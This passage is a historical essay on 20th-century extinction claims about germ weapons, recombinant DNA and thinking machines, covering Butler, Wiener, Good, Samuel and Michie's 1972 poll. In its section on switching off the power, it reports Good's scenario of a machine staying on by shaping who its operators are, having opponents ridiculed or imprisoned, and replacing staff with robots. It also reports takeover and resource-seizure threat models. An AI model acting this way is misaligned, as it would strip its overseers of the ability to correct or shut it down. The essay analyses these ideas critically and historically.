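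At its worst, myxomatosis cut the number of rabbits by more than 90%, according to *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights*, but it didn't drive them extinct. A biologist who wanted to argue in 1969 that an epidemic could kill every human being would have had to explain why people would fare worse than rabbits, even though people had doctors, quarantine and an understanding of disease.

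The comparison with rabbits has weaknesses. Rabbits can breed within months of birth, so the survivors soon rebuilt the population and passed on their resistance. People would need generations to do the same, and a drop in the virus's lethality after two years would come too late to save those who died in the first. The virus also doesn't have to keep getting milder, because a more aggressive strain may spread better once rabbits become resistant. The main evidence against extinction is that the virus left some rabbits alive even in the first few years, before much evolution had taken place.

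Myxomatosis also illustrates Rosebury's rule that a parasite usually fits only a few kinds of host. In 1951, Fenner and two other scientists injected themselves with the virus to calm public fears, and none fell ill.

### Confidence in medicine

Many doctors of the time also believed that infectious disease was disappearing. Antibiotics had made most bacterial infections curable, vaccines had nearly ended polio in rich countries, and in 1967 the World Health Organization (WHO) stepped up its campaign to eradicate smallpox. Macfarlane Burnet, another of the scientists who had injected themselves with myxoma virus, wrote with David White in the 1972 edition of *Natural History of Infectious Disease* that the future of the subject would most likely be "very dull". They allowed that a dangerous new disease might appear without warning but pointed out that none had in the past fifty years, a period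 that began shortly after the influenza of 1918 killed tens of millions of people.

Writers often illustrate this mood with a remark attributed to William Stewart, the US surgeon general, that it was time to close the book on infectious diseases, but nobody has found a source for it. The mood was real, though, and Lederberg complained about it in his talk of November 1969. He thought his contemporaries' optimism about having conquered bacterial disease was "incompletely justified" because bacteria were evolving resistance and antibiotics did nothing against most viruses. He also accused public health officials of refusing to think seriously about another great pandemic, natural or man-made, possibly because they felt they could do nothing about it.

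This confidence probably explains why ordinary doctors took so little interest in the question, but not why governments and their advisers declined to adopt the extinction claim, because the advisers on germ weapons were not confident at all.

### The United Nations and WHO reports

In December 1968 the UN General Assembly asked the secretary-general, U Thant, for an expert report on chemical and biological weapons. He appointed fourteen consultants from fourteen countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, Poland and India. They delivered a unanimous report in June 1969, which the United Nations published as *Chemical and Bacteriological (Biological) Weapons and the Effects of Their Possible Use* (1969). Like the signatories of the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, the consultants came from both sides of the Cold War. If they had agreed that germs could kill everyone, it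 would have been good evidence that the claim was broadly accepted.

One phrase in their introduction comes close to claiming extinction. They wrote that advances in science had made possible new chemical and biological weapons, some of which "could endanger man's future". But they didn't name a weapon or describe how this would happen, and the phrase could mean anything from extinction to a long period of misery. The rest of the report makes their meaning clearer. They thought new or reintroduced epidemics might cause deaths on the scale of the medieval plagues. They also observed that not everybody dies in an attack with a lethal agent, because terms like "lethal" describe probabilities.

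Their estimates for a single attack support the same conclusion. They compared weapons that one strategic bomber could use against unprotected people. A one-megaton nuclear bomb would affect up to 300 square kilometres and kill 90% of the people there. A biological weapon might affect up to 100,000 square kilometres, an area about the size of Iceland. Half the people there would fall ill, and a quarter would die if they had no medical treatment. The experts warned that such comparisons were artificial, but even their worst case for germs left three-quarters of the people in the affected area alive.

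To judge how a contagious disease might spread after an attack, they looked at past epidemics. The influenza of 1957 made perhaps 2.5 million of Czechoslovakia's roughly 14 million people ill, and killed about 0.2 per thousand of those who fell ill. They added that anyone old enough to remember 1918 would consider that mild. A yellow fever outbreak that began in Ethiopia in 1960 killed about 15,000 people, more than half of them before anyone had recognised the epidemic, because the area was so hard to reach. Remoteness delayed help in Ethiopia, but it could protect people elsewhere from being infected.

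The experts wrote that geneticists could deliberately alter a microbe's resistance to drugs or the features by which the immune system recognises it. They also thought that an attack on a large population might naturally give rise to more virulent strains, and that later epidemics could be worse than the first, but they called this "very much more speculative" than their other concerns. They cited myxomatosis, a rabbit disease that spread across Europe and into Britain after someone introduced it into France, as a warning that a disease might cross borders without permission. They did not discuss whether it might wipe out its host species.

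They concluded that nobody could predict how long the effects of large-scale use would last, or how they would change "the structure of society" and the environment. This describes lasting damage to a world in which people survive. In his foreword, U Thant repeated his earlier judgement that nuclear weapons were several orders of magnitude more destructive than chemical and biological ones.

The WHO had a separate group of consultants, including Lederberg and the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson. The group supplied material to the UN and published its own report, *Health Aspects of Chemical and Biological Weapons*, in 1970. The article *Chemical and biological weapons* sums up its findings. The consultants thought that even limited use of some agents could cause more illness than health services could handle, and that large-scale use might change the human environment in lasting and unpredictable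 ways.

Lederberg put the extinction of man in the title of his own statement, but the summary by the group he belonged to does not mention extinction. A joint report usually uses wording that its most cautious member can accept, so the omission does not prove that he had changed his mind. But the group had good reason to make the danger sound as serious as the evidence allowed. Martin Kaplan, who was helping to prepare the report at the WHO, wrote in a letter that it could have a very great influence towards outlawing biological warfare and might put the subject "on a par" with the control of nuclear weapons. A well-supported claim about extinction would have served that purpose better than anything else in the report.

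Like Lederberg, Meselson thought that governments were unlikely to choose a contagious agent, because it might spread back to their own side. An agent would have to be contagious to cause extinction, but most of those that armies had studied, such as anthrax, infect the people who breathe them in and largely do not spread further. Meselson still thought that military operations might start a widespread epidemic by accident, and that microbes released in an attack or even a field test could later emerge in a more virulent form. He wrote that developing and testing biological weapons could threaten all mankind, though he did not say that it could kill everyone.

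The public argument was mostly about the United States' use of tear gas and defoliants in Vietnam. Medical Tribune's *UN Report Outlines Dangers In Tear Gas, Defoliant Use* covered the WHO report almost entirely from that angle. It gave a figure of about 50,000 tons of chemicals sprayed over some 10,000 square kilometres, but included very little about a global epidemic.

### Nixon's decision and the treaty of 1972

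The American government reviewed its policy in 1969 at the request of the secretary of defense, Melvin Laird, whose memorandum is the first document in the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. Officials knew about contagion, and a paper from that October, *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents*, warns that an attacker would find it hard to confine the effects of germ weapons to a target area and that some diseases could spread beyond the people first infected.

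On 25 November 1969 President Nixon told reporters that the United States would renounce germ warfare. He explained in his written *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), printed in the Public Papers of the Presidents, that biological weapons have massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences and "may produce global epidemics and impair the health of future generations". The country would give up lethal agents and every other method of biological warfare, limit its research to defence, and get rid of its stocks.

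Few heads of government had spoken about a technology in such terms. Nixon accepted two of Lederberg's main premises, that biological weapons were unpredictable and that they might cause a global epidemic. But he warned of damage to the health of future generations, which assumes that humans would survive. He came closest to discussing human extinction at the end of the statement, where he said that mankind already holds "too many of the seeds of its own destruction". He offered this as a general reason for peace and did not apply it to germs in particular.

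Nixon also had a reason unrelated to extinction to give up the weapons. As Lederberg had argued, a nuclear power lost nothing by doing so. The UN experts had similarly argued that no nation would be less secure if everyone abolished these weapons.

Lederberg welcomed the decision, but in a postscript of April 1970 he regretted that the Soviet bloc had not matched it. He also saw that a promise to do only defensive research would be hard to check, since no country calls its military establishment a "Department of Offense". Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, according to the Nixon Library's *chemical biological warfare* (2023), a guide to its files. Members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile microbes or toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. The treaty came into force in March 1975 with no inspection system, and the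 Soviet Union, which had signed it, secretly built an enormous germ weapons programme.

In the preamble to the Biological Weapons Convention, the signatories resolve to exclude the use of these weapons "for the sake of all mankind" and call such use repugnant to the conscience of mankind, but they do not claim that it could cause extinction. To sign, a government needed only to believe that the weapons could cause a terrible epidemic, or merely that they were useless and disgusting.

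### Recombinant DNA

The debate over weapons had been about what soldiers or terrorists might do on purpose, but in 1974 biologists began to ask whether they might cause an epidemic themselves by mistake. They were copying recombinant DNA in bacteria, mostly *Escherichia coli*, which normally lives in the human gut.

On 26 July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published "Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules", a letter in *Science* asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would combine DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses with DNA that multiplies in bacteria. If such bacteria spread among people, the signatories wrote, they might increase the incidence of cancer and other diseases. They called this a potential risk that nobody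 had demonstrated. An increase in cancer would be a public health disaster, but it would fall far short of human extinction.

About 150 people met to discuss the question in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. The organisers left biological weapons off the agenda. One working group wrote in its report that military use was perhaps the greatest danger and asked for a treaty against it, but the final statement dealt with experiments in ordinary research. The statement sorted these experiments by estimated risk and matched each level to a level of containment. Containment meant secure laboratories and weakened microbes unlikely to survive outside them. The participants agreed not to do the most dangerous experiments for the time being. The US National Institutes of Health issued detailed guidelines based on the same principle in June 1976.

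With this approach, the scientists did not need to work out the worst case. If a microbe stays in the laboratory, or dies as soon as it leaves, it doesn't matter whether it could have killed a thousand people or everyone. They could agree on precautions even if they disagreed about how bad an escape would be. Lederberg attended but did not raise the future of the species. He worried that the recommendations would become law and hold up useful research.

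The most serious warnings about the long-term future came from biologists who thought the Asilomar conference had been too narrow. Robert Sinsheimer, who headed the biology division at the California Institute of Technology, explained his concerns in *New Scientist* in October 1975. He believed that evolution had kept the genes of bacteria largely separate from those of higher organisms. He feared that biologists who moved genes between the two might give microbes new ways of attacking plants and animals, with unforeseeable results. He wanted to confine the work to a few places with the strictest containment. Sinsheimer was considering all life over an evolutionary timescale, so his argument could easily have included extinction. But he did not identify a microbe that could cause it or explain how one might reach everybody.

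Erwin Chargaff, a biochemist whose measurements of DNA had helped others discover the double helix, was far angrier. In a letter to *Science* in June 1976, he attacked the choice of a gut bacterium as the host and asked whether a few ambitious scientists had the right to interfere with the results of millions of years of evolution. People could stop splitting the atom or visiting the moon, he wrote, but "you cannot recall a new form of life". This is a good point, and it distinguishes microbes from most other hazards, but a microbe that cannot be recalled will not necessarily cause extinction. Australia's rabbits, for example, have survived even though they could not get rid of the myxoma virus.

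Another critic, the biochemist Liebe Cavalieri, probably came nearest to an extinction claim. In the *New York Times Magazine* of August 1976, he warned that a single unnoticed accident might contaminate the whole Earth with a dangerous agent that nobody could remove. This addresses how a microbe might reach everyone, since people would not know to avoid it. But Cavalieri had no example of an agent that spreads unnoticed around the world and later kills everyone who carries it.

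In the best-known documents from the dispute, nobody argued step by step that recombinant DNA could kill every human being. The critics wrote about irreversible harm to life on Earth, and their opponents addressed the more definite question of whether a laboratory could start an epidemic at all. Stanley Cohen, who co-invented the technique, replied in *Science* in 1977 that the evolutionary wisdom Chargaff admired had also produced plague, smallpox and polio. The Harvard bacteriologist Bernard Davis divided the danger into three steps. An experimenter would have to produce a harmful organism by accident, it would have to infect somebody, and it would then have to spread in competition with microbes that natural selection had adapted to the same surroundings. Davis thought each step was unlikely and all three together extremely unlikely. His argument works best against accidents, since somebody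 who wanted a dangerous microbe could start with one that already spread well.

In June 1977, specialists in gut infections met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and agreed unanimously that inserting pieces of DNA could not make the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* cause an epidemic. This settled much of the argument about laboratory safety, and the American guidelines became steadily looser over the next few years. But the finding applied only to that strain, not to viruses designed to spread or to stranger possibilities such as mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. Biologists did not debate mirror bacteria as a serious threat until decades later.

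## How were thinking machines supposed to end human life, and who said so?

Anyone who warns that a thinking machine will end human life has to explain why it would act against people as well as how it would kill them, whereas a germ can kill without having any purpose. Popular accounts tended to skip this explanation. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, a feature in the business magazine Fortune, wrote that people had always been haunted by the idea that their own devices "might overwhelm and even destroy man himself". But machines could overwhelm people and still leave them alive, either by ruling over them (subordination) or by doing all their work better than they can, so that they have nothing to do (replacement). Humans would go extinct only if the machines killed them or if they died out for some further reason.

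### From Butler to Turing

Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand who later became a novelist, came to the subject through Darwin. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, he obtained *On the Origin of Species* shortly after he arrived and wrote about it for The Press, a Christchurch newspaper. On 13 June 1863 the newspaper printed his letter about machines, signed "Cellarius".

Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines* describes machines as a new kingdom of life that is developing far faster than plants and animals. In his account, people select machines as nature selects animals, and have already turned the clumsy clocks of the thirteenth century into the watch. People also keep giving machines more power to regulate themselves. Butler thought this power would one day serve machines as intellect serves us, and that humans would then be the inferior race.

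He didn't expect anyone to die of it. Man would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man", and would probably be better off as a domestic animal than he is in the wild. Machines would have to treat people well because people build, feed and repair them. If mankind died out, he wrote, the machines would be at least as badly off as the British would be if they lost every animal in the country. He saw that this protection would last only until machines could reproduce by themselves, which he thought was a very long way off. (John von Neumann worked out how a machine might do it in the 1940s.)

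Butler's letter ends by calling for people to wage "war to the death" on machines and destroy every one. Luke Muehlhauser's timeline of early warnings, *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), lists the letter as a warning of existential risk and quotes the call for war, but leaves out the passage about domestication. The label is defensible, since existential risk includes a permanent loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction, but Butler predicted that people would live fairly comfortably under the machines' rule.

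Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, first staged in Prague in 1921, introduced the word "robot". Its robots are artificial workers made from a substance like living flesh, which a factory sells all over the world, some of them as soldiers. People stop having children, and the robots rebel and kill everyone except a builder named Alquist, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do. One man cannot continue the species, so humans will die out, and armed robots in every country are at least a physical means of causing that. But the robots then face Butler's problem. They cannot reproduce and the instructions for making them have burned, so they beg Alquist to rediscover the secret.

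In Jack Williamson's novelette "With Folded Hands" (1947), the machines kill no one, but they again subordinate humans. They follow the rule "to serve and obey and guard men from harm" so thoroughly that they interfere in every part of life and perform brain surgery on people who resist. The new element is that the machines never rebel. They do what their maker told them, but he had not thought through what the instruction would mean.

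In about 1951, Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid much of the groundwork for computer science, gave a talk in Manchester called "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory". He argued that once machines began to think, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser). Machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He said we should expect them to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*, the 1872 novel in which Butler developed the ideas in his letter. Turing did not say what the machines would do with people after that.

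He was milder in "Can Digital Computers Think?", a BBC broadcast of May 1951, where the harm he described was mainly to human pride. He said that even if we could keep the machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments, we would feel greatly humbled as a species. He compared this to the possibility that pigs or rats might supersede us, and thought that the danger from machines, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years.

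### Wiener and the monkey's paw

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In December 1959 he lectured on the dangers of automation at a scientific meeting in Chicago, and *Science* printed a version the following May. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, starts by rejecting the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. His evidence was a program that played checkers (draughts). It reviewed the games it had played and changed how much weight it gave to different features of the board. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat the man who had programmed it. (The IBM programmer Arthur Samuel replied that a machine does not possess a will, according to Freethink's *AI doomerism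 isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*.)

Wiener's argument requires only that a machine work faster than people can follow, not that it be more intelligent than they are. He allowed that people might eventually understand any machine's behaviour, but perhaps long after it had finished its task. An operator with a working off switch still has to know that a disaster is coming in order to press it in time. Wiener compared an operator without this knowledge to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who has sound muscles but falls over because he cannot sense the position of his body.

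People often give bad instructions in ordinary life, but they usually notice the mistake and change the order. Wiener worried about machines that nobody could correct in time. The outcome would then depend entirely on the instructions the machine started with, so he concluded that we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

His main illustration is "The Monkey's Paw", a story by W. W. Jacobs. A sergeant major brings back from India a talisman that grants three wishes to each of three people. A friend takes it and wishes for £200. Soon an official from the factory where the friend's son works tells him that the son has died in the machinery. The company admits no responsibility but is sending £200 as consolation. The father then wishes for his son to come back, and when a ghost knocks at the door, he uses his last wish to send it away.

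The father gets exactly what he asked for. He wanted £200 and a living son, but he mentioned only the money because nobody would think of adding the other condition. He learns that the wish has killed his son only after it has come true. In the same way, a very fast machine might achieve a goal by sacrificing things that its owner had taken for granted. According to Freethink, Wiener had already used the story in an unpublished 1949 essay for the *New York Times*, where he predicted that machines would do what we ask them to do and not what we ought to ask.

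Wiener's industrial example is a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum output. The factory makes so many bottles he can't sell that he goes bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He had plenty of time to stop it but, like the patient with ataxia, he lacked the information he needed.

Only the military example could involve deaths on a large scale. Wiener thought that learning machines might well decide when to launch the missiles in a push-button war. A machine could not learn this from real wars, because humanity would probably be "already wiped out" before there had been enough of them to teach it. Programmers would have to train it on war games instead. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might win on points while sacrificing everything else, including "national survival".

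Here Wiener writes about the survival of a nation. One could extend his argument to the species by adding the fallout that the Russell–Einstein Manifesto had warned about five years earlier. But hydrogen bombs would then cause the extinction, and the machine would be a new way for the war to start.

In a separate argument, Wiener predicted that people would become subordinate to machines. Slave owners want their slaves to be both intelligent and obedient, but he thought nobody could be completely both, and that a clever Greek slave must often have dominated his Roman master. As machines improved, he expected "the catastrophe foreseen by Butler", the dominance of the machine, to come nearer. Freethink introduces Wiener as someone who warned of humanity's destruction. That description fits his unpublished essay better than it fits the article in *Science*. In the essay's last line, he wrote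 that we can live well with machines if we are humble "or we can be arrogant and die".

### Good, from extermination to redundancy

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on German ciphers during the war, was more explicit. On 17 December 1958 he gave a lecture at an IBM laboratory in New York State, which the company printed the following June as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). The lecture is mostly about the perceptron, a machine meant to learn to recognise shapes with a partly random network of artificial neurons, but on page 17 Good imagines a machine capable of designing a better machine. He expected an "explosion", after which machines would solve all the problems of science and people would not need to work. He wrote that this might lead to a Utopia or to "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled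 the problem. He added that the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings.

Extermination means killing everybody, so Good did name human extinction as a possible outcome. But he did not say why the machines would do it or how likely it was. He also did not say how they might do it, so by the standard used for the cobalt bomb, this barely counts as an individual claim. His remedy was also less safe than it sounds, since Williamson's machines already had the aim of serving human beings.

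Good (1962) returned to the subject in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, published in a book of scientific conjectures that he edited. He suggested building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. If people could do that, he argued, they could probably build one with the potential of a human baby at many times the expense, and then one with the potential of the baby Newton for only a little more. They could educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

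This time the problems he expected were unemployment and, because the machines would eliminate disease, overpopulation. He did not mention extermination. He saw a danger that the machines might come into conflict, and wanted there to be eventually only one, under the control of the United Nations. But he thought that if the Americans and the Russians each built one, the two would presumably meet at a summit and decide to join together.

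The name "intelligence explosion" comes from Good's next paper, from 1965, but the idea is older. A note to the 1962 essay refers readers to the IBM lecture and to a 1951 remark in a statistical journal. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, credit the idea itself to the 1965 paper.

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Good hardly defended this claim, though he later wrote that such a machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely and might solve problems created by "microbes and men". He put its value at about a "megakeynes", a million times what the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth to the world, but admitted that "the sign is uncertain", meaning the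 machine might do enormous harm instead. The harm he named was that the human race might be replaced, or "become redundant". He expected people to fear and respect the machines, and perhaps even to love them.

Good later became more pessimistic. In a 1998 autobiographical note, which James Barrat describes in *Our Final Invention*, he wrote that he now suspected "survival" in his opening sentence should be "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

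### The premises of the intelligence explosion

The argument of 1965 takes up only a few lines. An extract from Barrat's book on Gizmodo calls it a "simple and elegant proof", but it depends on a premise that Good does not state:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine, meaning one that can far surpass any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
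3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design still better ones, and so on, until they had left human intelligence far behind.

The third step follows from the first two, but the fourth does not, because a series of improvements can go on forever while the total gain stays small. Suppose the first machine has an intelligence of 1 on some scale, the second adds a half, the third adds a quarter, and each later machine adds half as much as the one before. Every machine is more intelligent than its designer, but none reaches 2. An explosion happens only if each improvement helps the designer enough to make up for the easiest improvements already being gone.

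Later writers have tried to express this mathematically. A toy version, which is not in Good's paper, is

dI/dt = k·I^p

Here I is the intelligence of the best designer available, dI/dt is how fast it grows, k is a positive number that sets the pace, and p determines how much a designer's intelligence affects the rate of improvement. If p is 0, intelligence makes no difference, and progress is steady. If p is 1, a designer who is twice as intelligent makes progress twice as fast, and if p is 2, four times as fast. In every row of the table, I starts at 1 and k is 0.1 per year, so intelligence initially grows at 10% a year.

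| p | Growth | After 5 years | After 9 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Steady | 1.50 | 1.90 | 3.00 |
| 1/2 | Speeds up, but more slowly than exponential growth | 1.56 | 2.10 | 4.00 |
| 1 | Exponential | 1.65 | 2.46 | 7.39 |
| 2 | Diverges | 2.00 | 10.00 | No value, because I becomes infinite in year 10 |

At p = 1, intelligence doubles about every seven years for as long as the equation holds. At p = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The first takes five years and the second two and a half, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten years. Calculus gives the same answer. When p is 2, the quantity 1/I starts at 1 and falls by exactly 0.1 a year, so it reaches zero after ten years, when I becomes infinite. For any other p above 1, intelligence also becomes infinite in a finite time, though it can take much longer. With p = 1.1 and the same k, it takes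 a hundred years.

The unstated premise in the fourth step determines p. If a better designer finds improvements faster than they become harder to find, p is above 0, but growth isn't exponential until p reaches 1. Good never argued for a particular value. In 1962 he said that going from an ordinary baby to the baby Newton would add little to the cost, and in 1965 that doubling the cost of a machine of ordinary human intelligence would probably make it ultraintelligent. Both remarks suggest that he expected large returns just above the human level, but he had no measurements to support them. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky treats this as a question about the growth rates of reinvested intelligence and calls the subject an open problem.

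The equation greatly simplifies the question. It treats intelligence as a single number, ignores the time needed to build and test hardware, and has no upper limit. Nothing physical becomes infinite, so the last row shows that the equation stops being usable before year 10. In 1962 Good considered whether machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought it "odds on" that there was none. He also used "explosive" in a fairly modest sense, to mean progress far faster than any science had ever made. Such progress could happen with p below 1 if k were large enough.

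No row of the table involves human deaths, since even an infinite I describes only how good a machine is at designing machines. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) ask how likely an intelligence explosion is and, separately, what its consequences would be. Good had addressed both questions in the same few lines, so readers could easily mistake his argument that an explosion was likely for an argument about its consequences.

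### Why switching off the power may fail

The machine's intelligence would matter much less if people could always turn it off, an option Turing had mentioned in 1951. In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) predicted an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades and proposed an association to deal with the dangers. He hoped for a thorough discussion of the safeguards by 1980.

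In a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, Good explained how a machine might stay switched on without using force against its operators. It could recommend whom to hire as operators, advise the owners to pay them well, and choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. It could have people who wanted to shut it down ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. Good concluded that we must watch the machines' "motivation", as we should with politicians.

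This is a good answer to anyone who thinks an off switch is enough, because somebody has to decide to press it, and a machine that gives advice can influence that person. But Good assumes the machine would want to stay on and doesn't explain why. His machine also kills only its opponents, as a tyrant does, and most of a tyrant's subjects usually survive him.

In 1966 the British writer C. Maxwell Cade, whom Muehlhauser also quotes, argued that a machine might gain power without seeking it, because governments would hand it over. A country that gave its machine all its information would get better advice than one that held some back, but it would also have surrendered control to the machine. Since that country would soon dominate the more cautious one, others would have to follow. Cade expected the process to end in a worldwide dictatorship with a single central authority, which would mean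 human subordination rather than extinction.

Good returned to the subject of extinction in 1970. He imagined that machines might take over and that men might become "redundant and ultimately extinct". He then asked whether this would be bad. If the machines were not conscious, nobody would be there to enjoy their "zombie world", and he gave it a value of zero. He thought that was better than a society in which most people live in misery, whose value he took to be negative.

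Redundancy does not itself kill people, and Good does not explain what would. In Butler's comparison with horses, redundancy led to a decline but not to extinction. The United States had roughly 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and only about 3 million in 1960, after tractors and lorries had taken over their work. Farmers stopped breeding animals they no longer needed, but people kept the rest for riding and racing. Redundant humans, unlike horses, would decide for themselves whether to have children. Good may have been thinking of a slow decline, neglect or deliberate killing, as the word "ultimately" fits all three.

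### The missing step

A machine far more intelligent than any person could control the world, with nobody able to switch it off, and everyone could still be alive. To argue that such a machine would cause human extinction, an author has to explain why its purpose would lead it to kill people or let them die, and how it would reach people in remote places such as Siberia or the middle of the Pacific.

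Wiener showed how a machine can do terrible harm without malice. His example, a factory that makes too many bottles, ruins its owner and then presumably stops. It would threaten everyone only if it went on to take the land, energy and materials that people need to live, and nobody could prevent it. Wiener did not go that far, but Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, whose work Burden and colleagues summarise, made roughly this argument after 2000. They reasoned that more resources and freedom from interference would help a machine achieve almost any goal. Bostrom's example, a machine that turns the whole Earth into a paperclip factory, is very close to Wiener's, except that bankruptcy does not stop it.

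Čapek's means of killing people was an army of robots, and Wiener's was hydrogen bombs that people had built. Good proposed nothing comparable. Anyone who explains how machines could kill everyone must also answer Butler's point that machines depend on people, since a computer of 1970 would have stopped soon after the last power station worker died. Good at least saw that the machines would need robots. He wrote in 1962 that machines would design robots, and in 1970 that they would replace their operators with robots. But he did not discuss whether robots could run the mines, factories and power stations the machines would need.

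Good could have replied that nobody should expect him to know the method, since a beginner playing a chess champion can be sure of losing without being able to predict a single move. Julius Lukasiewicz, who wrote in 1974 that an ultraintelligent machine might save humanity or make it redundant, similarly thought that a merely intelligent man could hardly predict its effects. This is a fair reason not to demand a detailed plan, and it resembles Lederberg's point that nobody could put a limit on an epidemic. But the beginner can predict defeat because the rules of chess define what the champion is trying to do. Good had no rule that defined his machine's goal, and in 1959 he thought it might just as well bring about a Utopia.

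## How did computer scientists respond to the warnings about machines between 1960 and the mid-1970s?

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had written a checkers program that learned to beat him, and Wiener used it as evidence for his warning. *Science* published Samuel's refutation in September 1960, four months after Wiener's article.

### Samuel's refutation

Samuel mainly argued that machines have no purposes of their own. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie", has no will, and puts out only what people have put in, apart from the occasional malfunction (extract in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). In his view, any apparent intentions were either specified in advance by the programmer or "subsidiary intentions" that followed from these by the programmer's rules. Samuel allowed that a program might one day change its own rules, and even that one machine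 might design a better one, but only after somebody had told it how to proceed.

The saying that nothing comes out that has not been put in can mean that everything a computer does follows from its program and its data, which is true of any working computer. It can also mean that the programmer knows what the computer will do, which is often false. Samuel defended the first claim in his reply to Wiener, who had attacked the second. Samuel himself could not have written down the moves his program used to beat him. The Edinburgh researcher Donald Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, notes that the program eventually played like a good county player, far better than Samuel did, and that this helped to discredit the cruder versions of the saying.

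Wiener's main worry, that people would give a fast machine the wrong purpose and find out too late, does not depend on the machine having a will. *The Virtuous Machine* (2018) identifies this worry with what researchers now call the value alignment problem. In Wiener's example of the bottle factory, the owner supplies the main intention, maximum output. Ordering more glass and running the production line all night would be subsidiary intentions, which the factory would reach by following the rules. It would ruin its owner by doing exactly what Samuel said a machine does. Wiener had used language similar to Samuel's when he warned that designers may lose an effective understanding of the machine's tactical intentions while there is still time to intervene. A later forum post, *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences*, highlights this passage.

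Samuel does answer Wiener's other argument, that a very intelligent machine, like a clever slave, would not stay obedient. A slave has desires of his own that don't come from his orders. If a machine's only goals are those its programmer specified, making it more intelligent need not make it less obedient.

Samuel held the same opinion twenty years later. In March 1981 he sent the mathematician P. R. Masani his comments on an earlier, more cheerful paper of Wiener's. Samuel (1981) called that paper level-headed and complained that Wiener had later developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". He thought events had shown these fears to be largely unjustified. But he also quoted with approval Wiener's 1952 view that the danger from machines lay in "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", not in an independent will. So the two men had agreed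 all along that machines have no will. They disagreed about whether human stupidity becomes more dangerous when people build it into a fast machine, and Samuel's argument about wills is irrelevant to that question.

The press carried both sides. Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* describes coverage that presented Wiener as a new and better educated Samuel Butler, while Freethink reproduces a 1960 newspaper page in which IBM's experts say that electronic brains are no threat to man's world. IBM sold computers, so it had a commercial reason to reassure people. In 1964 Burck told Fortune readers that a computer's conclusions are "the logical consequences of the data and program fed into it". This is true, but the bankruptcy of the bottle factory would also be a logical consequence of its program.

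### A poll of 67 computer scientists

Michie's article, published in *Nature* in February 1973, is mostly about programs that play games, interpret pictures and plan the actions of robots. Near the end, he reports a 1972 opinion poll of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or close to machine intelligence, the usual British name for artificial intelligence.

One question was how long it would take to build a computer with the intelligence of an adult human. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, the answers split roughly evenly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years. About two-thirds of the group did not expect such a machine until around 2022 or later, and hardly anyone expected it by 1978, the date Good had guessed ten years before the survey.

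Another question was about the risk of an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who replied called the risk "negligible", most of the others called it "substantial", and a few called it "overwhelming".

AI Impacts considers it unclear whether Michie ran the poll himself. Powell (2023), in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, a history based on Michie's papers and other archives, says that he did, and that he used the same questions at a meeting in Italy in June 1972. Michie does not explain how he found the 67 respondents, how many others declined, or how many of the 67 skipped the question about takeover. If all 67 answered it, about 33 thought the risk at least substantial, but if only 40 did, about 20 thought so. Some people may have skipped the question because they found it silly, which would make the field look more worried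 than it was. The answers are also vague, since one person might call a 5% chance substantial and another might reserve the word for 50%. Michie wrote that there was no objective basis for predicting the social impact of machine intelligence, and that one could only record samples of subjective opinion.

Even so, the poll shows that computer scientists were divided over whether machines were dangerous. About half of those who answered saw almost no risk, so the poll is not evidence that the field broadly accepted the warnings. But the even split also shows that computer scientists had not dismissed the warnings as science fiction.

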